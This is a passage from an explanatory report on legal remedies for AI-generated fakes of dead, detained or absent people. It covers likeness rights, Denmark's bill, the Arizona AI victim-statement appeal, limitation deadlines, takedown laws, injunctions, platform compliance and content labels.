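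American states mostly protect a dead person's identity as commercial property. California's right lasts 70 years after death and covers people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it through their death. Since 2025 it has also covered digital replicas in films, other audiovisual works and sound recordings, with damages of at least $10,000. Heirs cannot recover for uses before they registered their claim with the state, and few grieving families will register in the first week. New York's right lasts 40 years and applies only to people who lived there when they died. A December 2025 amendment tightened the requirement for consent from heirs or executors. Residence matters more than fame in these disputes. Marilyn Monroe's heirs lost a fight over her image in 2012 because a federal court treated her as a New York resident at her death in 1962, when the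 state recognised no such right.

These laws would do little for an ordinary person. Pretti lived in Minnesota, and the people who shared his picture were not selling anything. Companies sometimes go further than the law requires, but usually for famous people. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped its video app Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained, and said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask for the same.

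The NO FAKES Act, which its sponsors reintroduced in both houses of Congress in April 2025, would create a national right against realistic digital replicas of anybody's voice or likeness. Heirs would hold the right for ten years after the person's death and could renew it in five-year steps, up to 70 years, if they were actively using the voice or likeness in public. The renewal condition favours a singer's estate over a nurse's parents, although the first ten years would cover the period when a fake does most harm. The right would have limited exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody.

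### Denmark's bill

Denmark's government proposes to give everyone the same protection. Its culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 to ban people from sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent. Protection would last for 50 years after death. The proposed start date is 1 January 2027, though B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) quotes only a hope that the bill will take effect then. A Danish bill needs three readings to become law, and this one has already been delayed. The July 2025 draft held by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, had a start date of 31 March 2026, and by January 2026 EPRS expected it to start in July. The European Commission commented on the draft on 3 February, according to its IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026).

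Under the Digital Services Act, somebody must explain why an item is illegal, and a stranger's notice usually leaves that question open. The consent requirement in the Danish bill would supply a short reason, that the item is a realistic imitation to which the person did not agree. EPRS describes supporting notices in this way as a purpose of the draft. The person's reputation need not have been damaged, and the representative need not show that viewers believed the fake.

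If the two sides disagree about consent, the person who shared the imitation would normally have to prove that consent was given, as with permission to use a copyrighted photograph. They can produce a message or a contract, whereas the depicted person would have to prove that none exists. This matters most when the depicted person is dead or unconscious and cannot be asked. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a law firm's summary, explains that the Danish draft offered only civil remedies and left the injured party to pursue them, so a representative would still have to bring the claim.

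The exceptions will cause more trouble. Satire, parody and political or social criticism would stay lawful unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The think tank Justitia objected that Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation", and a member of parliament put that objection to the minister in Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*. Stampe, who has seen one of her own photographs turned into a video of her talking, told B.T. that courts would have to distinguish satire from an excuse, and that this would be difficult. For an absent person, a court's ruling comes late, after the platform has made its own decision, and an uploader can easily tell the platform that the material was satire.

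The draft protected foreigners too, so Pretti's family might have had a claim in Denmark that they lacked in Minnesota. Performers would get an additional right in their performances, also for 50 years after death, but only if they are citizens or residents of the European Economic Area (Teilmann-Lock, 2025, *Copyright extension*). *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes* (Visser, 2026) compares the Danish text with a similar proposal by Dutch MP Rosemarijn Dral.

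Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) raises a more basic concern, that rights like Denmark's can become assets. European law has traditionally treated a person's voice and image as part of their personality, which they cannot transfer, but Denmark modelled its right on the rights neighbouring copyright. An heir who controls consent can refuse a cruel fake, but can also license a flattering or profitable one, and the dead person has no say in either decision.

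| Law | Whom it protects after death | For how long | Could Alex Pretti's family have used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-law defamation | Nobody | – | No |
| German protection of dignity | Everybody | No fixed term, but it fades | Possibly in Germany, for an order but not for money |
| California | People whose identity has commercial value | 70 years | No, he lived in Minnesota |
| New York | Residents whose identity has commercial value, and performers | 40 years | No, for the same reason |
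| NO FAKES Act (bill) | Everybody | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | Probably, unless an exception applied |
| Danish bill | Everybody | 50 years | Probably, for posts shared in Denmark |

### Words the victim never spoke

An Arizona court has had to decide what a representative may say using someone's likeness, a question that owning a right in the likeness does not settle.

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021 and was convicted of manslaughter. At the sentencing in May 2025, after relatives and friends had spoken, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI version of her brother addressed the court.

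She had a right to speak. *Routing Victim Contact Through Prosecutors* (Arizona State Law Journal, 2025) explains that when a crime victim is dead, Arizona's Victims' Bill of Rights treats specified relatives as victims. The Arizona Court of Appeals' docket for *State v. Horcasitas* lists three crime victims by their initials, including S.W., and shows that they have their own lawyer.

The figure in the video introduced itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile, and genuine footage of him appeared between the synthetic parts. But it also called itself "a true representation" of who he had been, and it told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness and that in another life the two could have been friends. Wales wrote those lines, and *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that she meant them to sway the judge. The family's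 own position was different. In an Associated Press account carried by Newsday, the judge, Todd Lang, noted that the relatives had asked for the maximum sentence, while the video let Pelkey speak "from his heart as you saw it".

Lang said he loved the AI and felt that the forgiveness was genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the most he could give because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* adds that Horcasitas got a concurrent term of more than two years for endangerment, although the state had wanted consecutive terms.

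Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, told ABC News in a report carried by WOKV that he had received no advance notice of the video. He did not object when Wales played it, so the appeal judges could step in only for fundamental error, a mistake serious enough to make the proceeding unfair. Horcasitas argued that the lifelike figure lent authority and authenticity to things that Pelkey never said. The state and the family replied that the video was plainly credited to Wales and no different from others that courts see at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state also argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things, and because they matched something he had written, which another brother read out in court.

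On 30 September 2026 three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction, vacated the sentence and ordered resentencing. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The judges compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, which the Arizona Supreme Court had considered in *State v. Rose*. Those photographs came close to the limit of what a court may consider, but they recorded something that happened. The video showed Pelkey's thoughts as his sister imagined them, which the judges said "erases the interpretive distance" between her belief and his own voice. The figure said it was AI, but that did not help because it then claimed to represent him truly. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the judges wrote. They did not object to the genuine footage.

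Even a friendly fabricated message can do harm, and the video may have harmed the man it forgave. The judges admitted that they could not tell exactly how it had affected the sentence, only that it had played a part. Lamm's explanation is plausible. He had argued that Pelkey started the confrontation, and the video then showed the judge a "kinder, more gentle" Pelkey. A judge who admires the victim more may punish the killer more, whatever the victim seems to ask for.

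Wales has a fair reply. No jury saw the video, since she made it after the verdict. She told Gault that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned it once, although the court's opinion quotes several references. In a CNN report republished by KVIA, she calls the video "an opinion". In the same report, Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, proposes that opposing lawyers should see such material beforehand and be able to object. Advance notice would have helped Lamm, but it would not have answered the court's objection to the attribution. Everyone in the room knew that a computer had made the picture, but the video did not make clear, at the point where it expressed forgiveness, that this was Wales's guess.

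Wales intends to read the same lines herself at the new hearing, before the same judge. She told Gault that the sentiment will not change, only "the delivery method". Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, also says the fault lies in presenting statements as coming directly from the victim. When his sister reads them aloud, they become evidence of what she thinks, and a judge can discount them accordingly.

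The ruling concerns punishment by the state, where the defendant has a right to reliable information. It does not stop a family from showing such a video at a memorial or, as Wales did, on YouTube. Under the Danish bill, a family's consent would probably make such a video lawful, because the bill requires permission, not accuracy. Even so, the court's reasoning applies well to someone answering a fabrication. The juror's sister can say, "She is sequestered and has not seen this video, and the hotel log shows where she was." She can repeat what the juror told her before the trial, with the date. She can say that the juror would never talk like that, if she makes clear that this is her own view. She should not post "I never said this" from the juror's account, and an AI video of the juror denying it would be worse. Viewers would then have to choose between two synthetic jurors, and the sister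 would lose her best argument, that her side uses only real recordings.

Levy Armstrong's message from jail avoided the problem because she spoke the words herself. A representative who can get even thirty seconds on the telephone with a detained person should record the call, with permission and within the jail's rules. The law on replies separately determines what heirs may demand that a newspaper print.

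### When the claim expires

Removal notices under the Digital Services Act or the TAKE IT DOWN Act have no filing deadline, but lawsuits do, and for defamation it is often only a year. Three rules determine whether that year can run out before the person knows about the fabrication.

Under the single-publication rule, the time limit for suing starts once, when the publisher first releases the item, however many people see it later. English law used to restart the time limit with each new sale. In 1848 the Duke of Brunswick sent a servant to buy a copy of a newspaper that had libelled him 17 years earlier, and the court treated the sale as a new publication. Parliament ended this in 2013 for repeat publication by the same publisher. New York's highest court applied the single-publication rule to websites in 2002, and held that adding unrelated material to a site does not restart the time limit.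 If a different account reposts the fake, that counts as a new publication, so the victim may have a claim against the reposter after the claim against the forger has expired.

A discovery rule starts the limitation period only when the person learns of the item or reasonably should have. American courts usually refuse to apply it to published defamation, reasoning that anyone can find a published statement. In *Hebrew Academy of San Francisco v. Goldman* (2007), California's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a statement in an oral history of which fewer than ten copies existed. The plaintiffs discovered the statement about nine years after publication, and the court held that they had sued too late. A video posted by an account that blocks the victim's family is hardly easier to find, but a court following that case might well treat it the same way.

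Tolling pauses the time limit for suing while someone is unable to sue. California pauses it for people who lack legal capacity, and for up to two years for prisoners. The incapacity or imprisonment must already exist when the claim arises, so someone arrested the day after a fake appears gets no pause. In *Austin v. Medicis* (2018), a California appeal court also excluded people held in jail before trial. New York pauses the limit for "insanity", which its courts define as an overall inability to function, but not for imprisonment. In England, the one-year limit starts when a person regains capacity. Prisoners there must ask the court to waive the deadline, and the court considers when they learned the facts.

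Leaving aside waivers, the claim dies before the person learns of it whenever

time from publication to discovery > limitation period + pause

Suppose someone posts a fake confession on 1 March 2026 and the depicted person first learns of it on 1 March 2031. The person might be a prisoner whose sentence ends that day, a patient who regains capacity that day, or someone who was free all along but never came across it. The table gives the last day to sue the original poster.

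| Law | Prisoner | Patient | Unaware person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York defamation | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2032 | 1 March 2027 |
| English defamation, without a waiver | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2032 | 1 March 2027 |
| California defamation | 1 March 2029 | 1 March 2032 | 1 March 2027 |
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | 1 March 2034 | 1 March 2034 | 1 March 2034 |
| German civil claim | 31 December 2034 | 31 December 2034 | 31 December 2034 |

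The NO FAKES bill allows three years from when the person could reasonably have found the fake, so the dates given for it assume that they could not have found it sooner. Germany also allows three years, counted from the end of the year in which the victim learns the facts, but generally bars claims after ten years even if the victim never learned them. The patient does better than the others in all three defamation rows, and the unaware person never does better than the prisoner. Legislators thought much more about coma than about people who don't know they have been defamed, perhaps because a libel in a newspaper was hard to miss.

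India allows one year from publication to sue for libel, but Sanchi learned of the Babydoll Archi account more than four years after the first upload. By then she could no longer sue over anything posted before July 2024, about three-quarters of the time the account had existed, unless a court accepted that the forger had concealed the posts by fraud. The deadline does not apply to the criminal case.

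A victim who knows about the fake but not whom to sue may also miss the deadline for suing. California's Supreme Court made a narrow exception for this in *Bernson v. Browning-Ferris Industries* (1994), which concerned an anonymous dossier about a Los Angeles councilman. A defendant who deliberately hides their identity may lose the right to rely on the deadline if the plaintiff has searched diligently. In California a plaintiff can also sue an unnamed defendant and add the name later, which is safer than relying on that exception.

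In England, a defamation claim ends when the depicted person dies. In California, a claim still open at death passes to the estate, which can sue until the original deadline or six months after the death, whichever is later.

A representative should therefore count the deadline from the first upload and assume that nothing pauses it. Some representatives, such as guardians, can sue on the person's behalf. Those who cannot may still ask the publisher to sign an agreement suspending the deadline. For a prisoner, the most useful step may be a letter telling him about the fake, because he can sue from prison once he knows. In Germany that letter would start his three-year deadline, but in New York he may lose his claim without it.

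## Having the fabrication removed

Asking the platform to take a fabrication down is usually the fastest way to stop people from watching it, since a lawsuit may take years to succeed. The platform's legal obligations depend mainly on what the fabrication shows. In the United States, a platform has 48 hours to remove a fake nude of a prisoner but no deadline for removing a fake video of him confessing to murder.

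### A request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Section 3 of the US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry what their users post, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It does not cover email, broadband providers or most sites that choose their own material, such as a newspaper with reader comments.

Suppose someone posts a fake nude video of the sequestered juror. Her sister's written request must contain a signature, contact details, enough information to find the video, and a statement that the juror herself believes in good faith that she did not consent. It should also include any facts that help the platform judge consent, such as that the juror has been in a guarded hotel without a phone since before the video appeared. The sister does not have to prove that the video is fake, because the Act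 covers genuine images too, so a representative reporting an intimate image can skip most of the forensic work. She does not have to show harm either. The Act's criminal offence requires harm or an intent to cause it, and exempts matters of public concern, but the removal section has neither condition.

The platform must remove the video as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after it receives a valid request. Within that time it must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the removal section) says in its guidance to businesses that the person making the request does not have to list the copies. The law firm Orrick points out in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that it remains unclear what counts as a reasonable effort. "Identical" is also unclear, because a slightly trimmed copy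 would match the original in a PDQ comparison but not in a cryptographic one, and a platform could defend either test.

A newly generated picture of the same person does not count as a copy under any interpretation. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* warns that a generator can produce new images faster than a victim can report them. Each platform's duty also covers only its own site, so the sister has to send a separate request to every site. The FTC encourages but does not require platforms to share fingerprints through StopNCII, or through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children if the person is a minor.

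The person who posted the video has no statutory way to object. The platform need not tell them about the request, hear their side or restore the video if the request was false, though it may choose to do all of this. It also runs little legal risk by removing too much, because the law protects good-faith removals.

If the platform ignores the request, the Act gives the juror no right to sue it, but her sister can complain to the FTC. The agency began enforcing the rules on 19 May 2026 and opened a complaints website the same day (FTC, 2026). The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 companies, including Meta, X and TikTok, to remind them of the deadline. On 20 May the agency sent warning letters to 12 sites that seemed to offer no way to request removal. The sites had "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude. The letters were not formal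 findings of violation. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation.

In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), for people whose images were still up 48 hours after they had asked for removal. By early December it did not appear to have brought a case against any platform for failing to remove content. Prosecutors have moved faster against the people who publish such images. Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter into Effect* (2026) reported one conviction and two recent arrests under the Act's criminal provisions. In June the Justice Department seized websites that carried fake nudes of well-known women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

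The Act's main limit is that it covers only intimate images, meaning nudity or sexual acts. Techdirt notes that pictures of people in bikinis or lingerie fall outside the definition, although Grok was producing non-consensual bikini pictures of real people in early 2026. The altered photograph of Levy Armstrong, the image of Pretti with a gun and the face that strangers attached to Steven Grove's name would not qualify either.

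### What 48 hours leaves to save

Suppose the sister sends her request six hours after the video goes up, and the platform uses all of its 48 hours. With a half-life of 12 hours, exposure reaches 1 − 2^(−54/12), or 96%, by the time the video is 54 hours old. It was 29% when she sent the request, so about two-thirds of all the views happen while the platform is holding a valid request.

The share of the remaining views that a removal prevents depends only on how long the platform takes:

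share of remaining views prevented = 2^(−response time/half-life)

If a post's views have a half-life of 12 hours, removing it 48 hours after a notice prevents 6% of the views still to come when the notice arrives, whether that is at hour 6 or hour 60. Removing it within two hours prevents at least 89%. On X, the sister's notice at hour 6 would come too late to prevent most views, because the median tweet has had 96% of its views by then. On YouTube, where the half-life is six days, a removal at hour 54 would still prevent 77% of the views.

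But the formula gives every view equal weight. A single view by an employer who searches for the juror's name next year may matter more to her than a thousand views by strangers on the first evening. Techdirt describes the fear that a future employer will find the images as one of the harms to victims of fake nudes. Late removal can still prevent an employer from finding the fabrication, provided that the copies are removed too.

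### Other countries and copyright law

The EU's Digital Services Act covers all illegal content, including a fake confession video if national law makes it unlawful. It sets no deadline in hours, but platforms must confirm that they have received a notice, decide on it in a timely and careful way, and tell the sender the result. A platform can lose its immunity from liability if it does nothing about a notice that makes the illegality plain without a detailed legal examination. A representative should therefore attach evidence that the item is false, such as a hotel log or the unaltered photograph.

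The uploader receives reasons for the decision, and either side has at least six months to complain to the platform, which may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. After that they can go to court or to an independent dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from the complaint procedure. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing notices from people who often send plainly unfounded ones.

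Platforms give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise. The interviews in *There is literally zero funding* (2026) suggest that this helps most where the law is simple. One flagger reported a very high success rate with intellectual property, and contrasted it with "gray or political content". Others complained that some platforms were slow to delete accounts linking to illegal material elsewhere, and that Instagram videos vanish before anyone can preserve them. An invented confession is closer to the grey content than to intellectual property, because somebody has to decide that it is false.

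India's deadlines are much shorter. Amendments to its IT Rules took effect on 20 February 2026 and cut the time for acting on a court or government order from 36 hours to three. The limit fell from 24 hours to two for complaints about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, which individuals can make themselves or have anyone make on their behalf. Impersonation includes "artificially morphed images", so the two-hour rule covers many fakes that the American Act does not. Anyone who knew Sanchi could have complained about her pictures under this rule, sexual or not, if they had seen them. Platforms that miss the deadline risk losing their legal immunity. India's Internet Freedom Foundation objected that such short limits leave no room for human review, which seems likely for a platform that receives thousands of complaints overnight.

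The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act requires platforms to remove illegal material "swiftly" once they know of it. In February 2026 the government announced plans to use the Crime and Policing Bill to set a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images shared without consent, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Like the American Act, the plan would not cover a fake confession.

Copyright is the oldest of the American routes. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a platform keeps its immunity only if it removes material "expeditiously" after a proper notice from the copyright owner. The notice must allege copying rather than falsehood, and the owner is normally whoever took the photograph. Sanchi could probably have claimed copyright in any selfies the forger used, but not in pictures that friends took of her. If an on-duty federal employee photographed Levy Armstrong's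 arrest, the photograph has no copyright under US law. A video generated only from a written request may copy no one's work.

The DMCA lets the uploader contest a removal by sending a counter-notice. In it, they swear that the removal was a mistake, give their name and address, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform forwards this to the claimant and restores the item after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues first. A forger who dislikes giving an address probably won't send a counter-notice. If one does, it can be hard for an absent person to stop the item being restored, because a prisoner, for example, has very little time to find a lawyer. The owner of an American work must also register the copyright before suing, and the Copyright Office charges $800 to do this quickly.

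| Rule | What it covers | Time limit | What the uploader can do | Views gone by the limit, if the notice arrives at hour 6* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate images | 48 hours | Nothing under the Act | 96% |
| Digital Services Act | Anything illegal | No fixed limit | Get reasons, complain, go to a dispute body | – |
| India, individual complaint | Nudity, sexual acts, impersonation | 2 hours | Appeal to a government committee | 37% |
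| India, official order | Unlawful material | 3 hours | Challenge the order in court | 41% |
| UK plan of February 2026 | Intimate images | 48 hours | Depends on the final rules | 96% |
| US copyright law | Copied works | "Expeditiously" | Send a counter-notice | 83% if it takes 25 hours |

*With a half-life of 12 hours.

### An invented confession

Suppose a man is in an American jail awaiting trial for murder, and somebody posts an entirely AI-generated video in which he admits the killing to a cellmate. His lawyer cannot use the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because the video contains no nudity, or make a copyright claim, because it copies no photograph.

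The lawyer will probably start with the platform's own rules, which differ between platforms. Since 2024 YouTube has accepted privacy complaints about realistic AI imitations of a person's face or voice. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* confirms that the process still covered AI deepfakes in May 2026. YouTube weighs whether viewers could identify the person, whether the video is parody or of public interest, and, for well-known people, whether it shows them committing a crime. It may give the uploader 48 hours to remove the video before starting its own review. In July 2024 Meta stopped removing videos solely because they were manipulated. It now mostly labels them, unless they break another rule, such as the one against bullying. A platform can change such rules at any time, and an American user has no legal right to have them enforced.

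Suing the platform rarely works, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects it from being treated as the publisher of what users post. Section 230 also limits what states can require of platforms. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a 2024 California act that made large platforms block or label deceptive election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230.

Likeness rights may offer a way around this, since Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a television presenter found her photograph in a dating advertisement. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia counted her state right of publicity as intellectual property, so she could sue the platform. The federal appeals court for the western states exempts only federal intellectual property claims from Section 230, so the same claim would probably fail in California.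 Most states' likeness rights would not cover the confession, because nobody is using it to sell anything. Tennessee's rule is broader because it depends on whether the person gave permission. The NO FAKES bill would create a national removal procedure for realistic replicas, sexual or not.

Platforms also make their own exceptions. Reddit received a copyright notice on behalf of a representative of an Indian religious leader over an AI-animated video that showed the leader under a shower of money. Reddit left the video up as fair use, according to a report reposted on chat.macaw.me. That was reasonable for a joke about a powerful man. But someone who posts the confession could also call it satire, and the reviewer would have to decide without hearing from the man in jail.

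His position would be better in Europe. He could send a notice under the Digital Services Act relying on defamation law and, in Denmark, if the bill passes, on his lack of consent. Data protection law may help as well. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an advertisement that falsely presented a Romanian woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The website had removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the operator should have checked that the advertiser was the woman herself before publishing such sensitive data. Such checks could prevent an unlawful fake from appearing at all, though few social networks could check every post in that way.

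### Asking a judge

If the platform refuses, the lawyer can ask for an interim injunction, a temporary order that a judge makes before trial, sometimes within a day and without hearing the other side. An American judge asks whether the applicant will probably win, whether waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair, and whether the order is fair to both sides and good for the public. A fabricated confession that potential jurors are watching would seem to meet these tests easily.

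However, American courts presume that an order forbidding speech in advance is unconstitutional. The leading case, *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), also involved a confession. A judge had barred reporters from publishing what Erwin Simants, accused of murdering six members of a family, had admitted to the police and others. The US Supreme Court held the order invalid. It accepted that the publicity might affect the trial, but said the judge could have moved or postponed the trial, or questioned the jurors more closely.

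Simants really had confessed, and a forged confession deserves less protection than reports of a real one. California's Supreme Court allows judges to forbid someone to repeat a statement once a trial has shown that it is defamatory. In Texas, a judge may order the defendant to delete such a statement but may not forbid them to repeat it. Before trial, a judge can only predict that the video will turn out to be false, and a wrong prediction would suppress lawful speech. That concern is weaker if jail records show that the man was alone in a cell on the date in the video. A narrow order also helps, because one that covers a particular recording and near-identical copies, with the recording's digital fingerprint attached, forbids much less than one against "any claim that he confessed". Even so, the lawyer can't count on getting a narrow order before trial.

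A court order must also be directed at someone, and the poster may be anonymous. The lawyer can sue "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena that makes the platform reveal the account's details. Many American courts first require the claimant to notify the poster and produce real evidence, because people have a right to speak anonymously. This takes weeks, and the details may lead only to a throwaway email address. Even if the man wins, Section 230 can still protect the platform from an order to remove the video. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a San Francisco lawyer had won a default judgment over Yelp reviews because the reviewer never contested the case. The judge ordered Yelp to delete the reviews, but California's Supreme Court reversed that part. Platforms often remove an item when they see such a judgment, but they do so voluntarily.

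In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts may order a platform to remove copies of an unlawful post and equivalent versions of it, worldwide if international law allows. A Frankfurt appeals court applied similar reasoning in March 2025, after fake videos showed Eckart von Hirschhausen, a German doctor and television presenter, advertising weight-loss products. In interim proceedings he brought, the court held that once he had reported one video, Meta had to look for near-identical versions without waiting for further notices. This duty helps a representative more than a right to report each copy separately.

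English judges can make orders against "persons unknown", as one did in 2003 when someone offered newspapers stolen copies of an unpublished Harry Potter book. The Delhi High Court made a similar order in 2023 against unnamed people who were using AI to imitate the actor Anil Kapoor, though Kapoor had lawyers and a valuable name, and few prisoners have either. In defamation cases, English judges normally refuse an interim order if the defendant intends to prove the statement true, unless it is plainly false. That rule should matter less for a forged video, because its maker is unlikely to come to court to defend it. If views have a half-life of 12 hours, even an order made at hour 72 comes after 98% of them. The order could still be well worth getting for the man in jail, because the audience that matters most to him is the jury, which may not be chosen for another year.

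### Whether platforms comply

The best experiment on removal predates the American deadline. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated nude images of people who do not exist and posted 50 of them on X. They reported half as copyright infringements and half under X's rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks, as Hindi (2026) recounts in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*

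The samples were small, but the gap is too wide to be chance. If X had been removing the posts in even 11% of such reports, a run of 25 failures would happen only about one time in 20. The researchers kept the audience for the posts small, so X might have treated them as less urgent, but that applied equally to both groups. Li concluded that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies". This supports having a statute, though it doesn't prove that the new one works as well as copyright law. A platform that ignores a copyright notice may face a lawsuit from the owner, whereas only the FTC can enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act against it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that she expects uneven enforcement, and that X will face few consequences because it is close to the administration.

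Indicator checked 16 apps and services three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found some way to report fake intimate images on all but Apple's. On some of them, including Bluesky, it found no form for people without an account, although the FTC's guidance tells platforms to make reporting easy for them. The lack of a form can matter more to a representative than to a victim, because a mother who has never used Bluesky may be acting for a son who has. Forms can also be hard to find, because advertisements for paid removal services can push the official pages down the search results, as Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* cites a report by CDT, a digital rights group, that criticises reporting processes as opaque and inconsistent.

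Sites that specialise in fake pornography respond very differently to removal requests. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one that seems to honour neither copyright notices nor requests under the Act. Another keeps a growing list of performers and publishers who have asked it not to host their material. The message board 4chan has instructions for requesting removal, but getting anything removed is difficult.

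A detailed notice may do better than a bare link. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of film piracy on Telegram, compared rights holders who valued supporting context in reports with those who wanted only the address. Telegram removed a median of 31.4% of the posts reported by the first group and 12.7% of those reported by the second. This is weak evidence, because only three of the 14 teams that responded had asked for bare links, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, adding two sentences of context and a link to the original photograph takes a representative very little effort.

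### Removing what should have stayed

Making fakes easier to remove also makes genuine material easier to remove. Pfefferkorn argues that the TAKE IT DOWN Act's short deadline, large fines and protection for mistaken removals all push platforms toward removing material. She worries particularly about the effect on trans people, sex workers whose images are consensual, and political speech. President Trump added to these concerns when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too."

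Some rough arithmetic supports her. The expected cost of refusing a request is

chance that the request is valid × chance of a penalty × $53,088

If a platform thinks a request has a 1% chance of being valid, and that the FTC would punish one failure in a hundred, refusing has an expected cost of about $5. That is more than most posts earn for a platform, and careful review costs money as well. The platform will therefore tend to remove the post even when it believes the request is almost certainly false. It would have less reason to do so if mistaken removals also cost it something, or if senders were penalized for false requests.

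Copyright law penalises false removal requests, but the results are not encouraging. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents an infringement must pay damages, but an honest mistake is a defence, even if it is unreasonable. In 2015 Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, won about $25,000 from a man who had used a false copyright claim to remove a journalist's interview with him. He never came to court. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) reports that people still exploit the system and that abusers increasingly use AI. In a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth* (2026), Brandon Butler accuses politicians of using copyright notices to remove critical news from search results. People have also sent Google dozens of forged court orders for the same purpose.

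The volume of removal requests makes careful checking unlikely. In the first half of 2026, copyright owners asked Microsoft to remove 254.7 million links from its Bing search engine, about 16 a second, in requests that met the formal requirements. Microsoft accepted 99.71% of them. Most of the links probably did lead to pirated material, so the acceptance rate does not measure error. But if only one accepted link in a thousand led to a lawful page, Bing dropped about 254,000 lawful pages from its results in six months.

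Supporters of the TAKE IT DOWN Act have good arguments too. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* welcomes the FTC's letters as a sign that platforms will finally have to respond. Meta's head of women's safety, Cindy Southworth, told Indicator that her company supports the law and had complied for months before the deadline. The strongest evidence for the law is the failure of X's voluntary process. Wrongly removing a consensual nude harms the person who posted it, but leaving up a fake one usually harms its victim more. This reasoning is much weaker for a fake confession, because a real confession is news. If the same 48-hour rule applied to every alleged fake, an official could have a real video of misconduct taken down by calling it AI.

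Wrongly removing a genuine video can permanently reduce its audience. If a news video's views have a half-life of 12 hours and a platform takes it down at hour 8, it has received only 37% of its expected views, and few of the missing viewers will look for it when it returns two weeks later. The uploader may also be unable to contest the removal promptly. A prisoner whose genuine video of a beating is removed after a false copyright notice faces the same obstacles to sending a counter-notice as a prisoner trying to have a fabrication removed.

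Nobody outside the platforms can yet know how often either kind of mistake happens under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because platforms do not have to publish figures. Techdirt asks them to report how many requests they receive, how many they reject, how long removal takes and how often they restore content, and to name the companies that file requests on others' behalf. The European system shows that publication is not enough. Platforms there send their reasons for each removal to a public database, but a trusted flagger in *There is literally zero funding* said that the data on flaggers' reports "does not reflect reality". The flaggers suspect that platforms record many removals of illegal material as terms-of-service violations, which hides the flaggers' part in them.

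## Labels and what viewers believe after seeing one

Meta now puts a visible label on most manipulated videos to show viewers that they were made or altered with AI. Platforms and legislators like labels because the video stays up, so a mistaken label harms the uploader less than a wrongful removal, and because nobody has to decide whether the man in jail really confessed to his cellmate. A label helps him only if the people who watch the video see it and it changes what they believe about him.

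### How a label reaches the viewer

Most labels depend on four steps. The AI tool has to mark the file when it makes the picture or video. The mark has to survive cropping, compression, screenshots and whatever else happens to the file on its way around the internet. The platform has to look for the mark and recognise it, and then it has to show a label where people will notice it. If each step's success rate is a share of the files that got through the step before, then

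share of fakes labelled = marked × surviving × recognised × shown

If labeling a fake takes four steps and each works 90% of the time, only 66% of fakes get labeled. A forger can also use a tool that adds no mark, such as a freely downloadable model that he runs on his own computer after deleting the marking code. The first step then always fails, and the platform has no mark to read.

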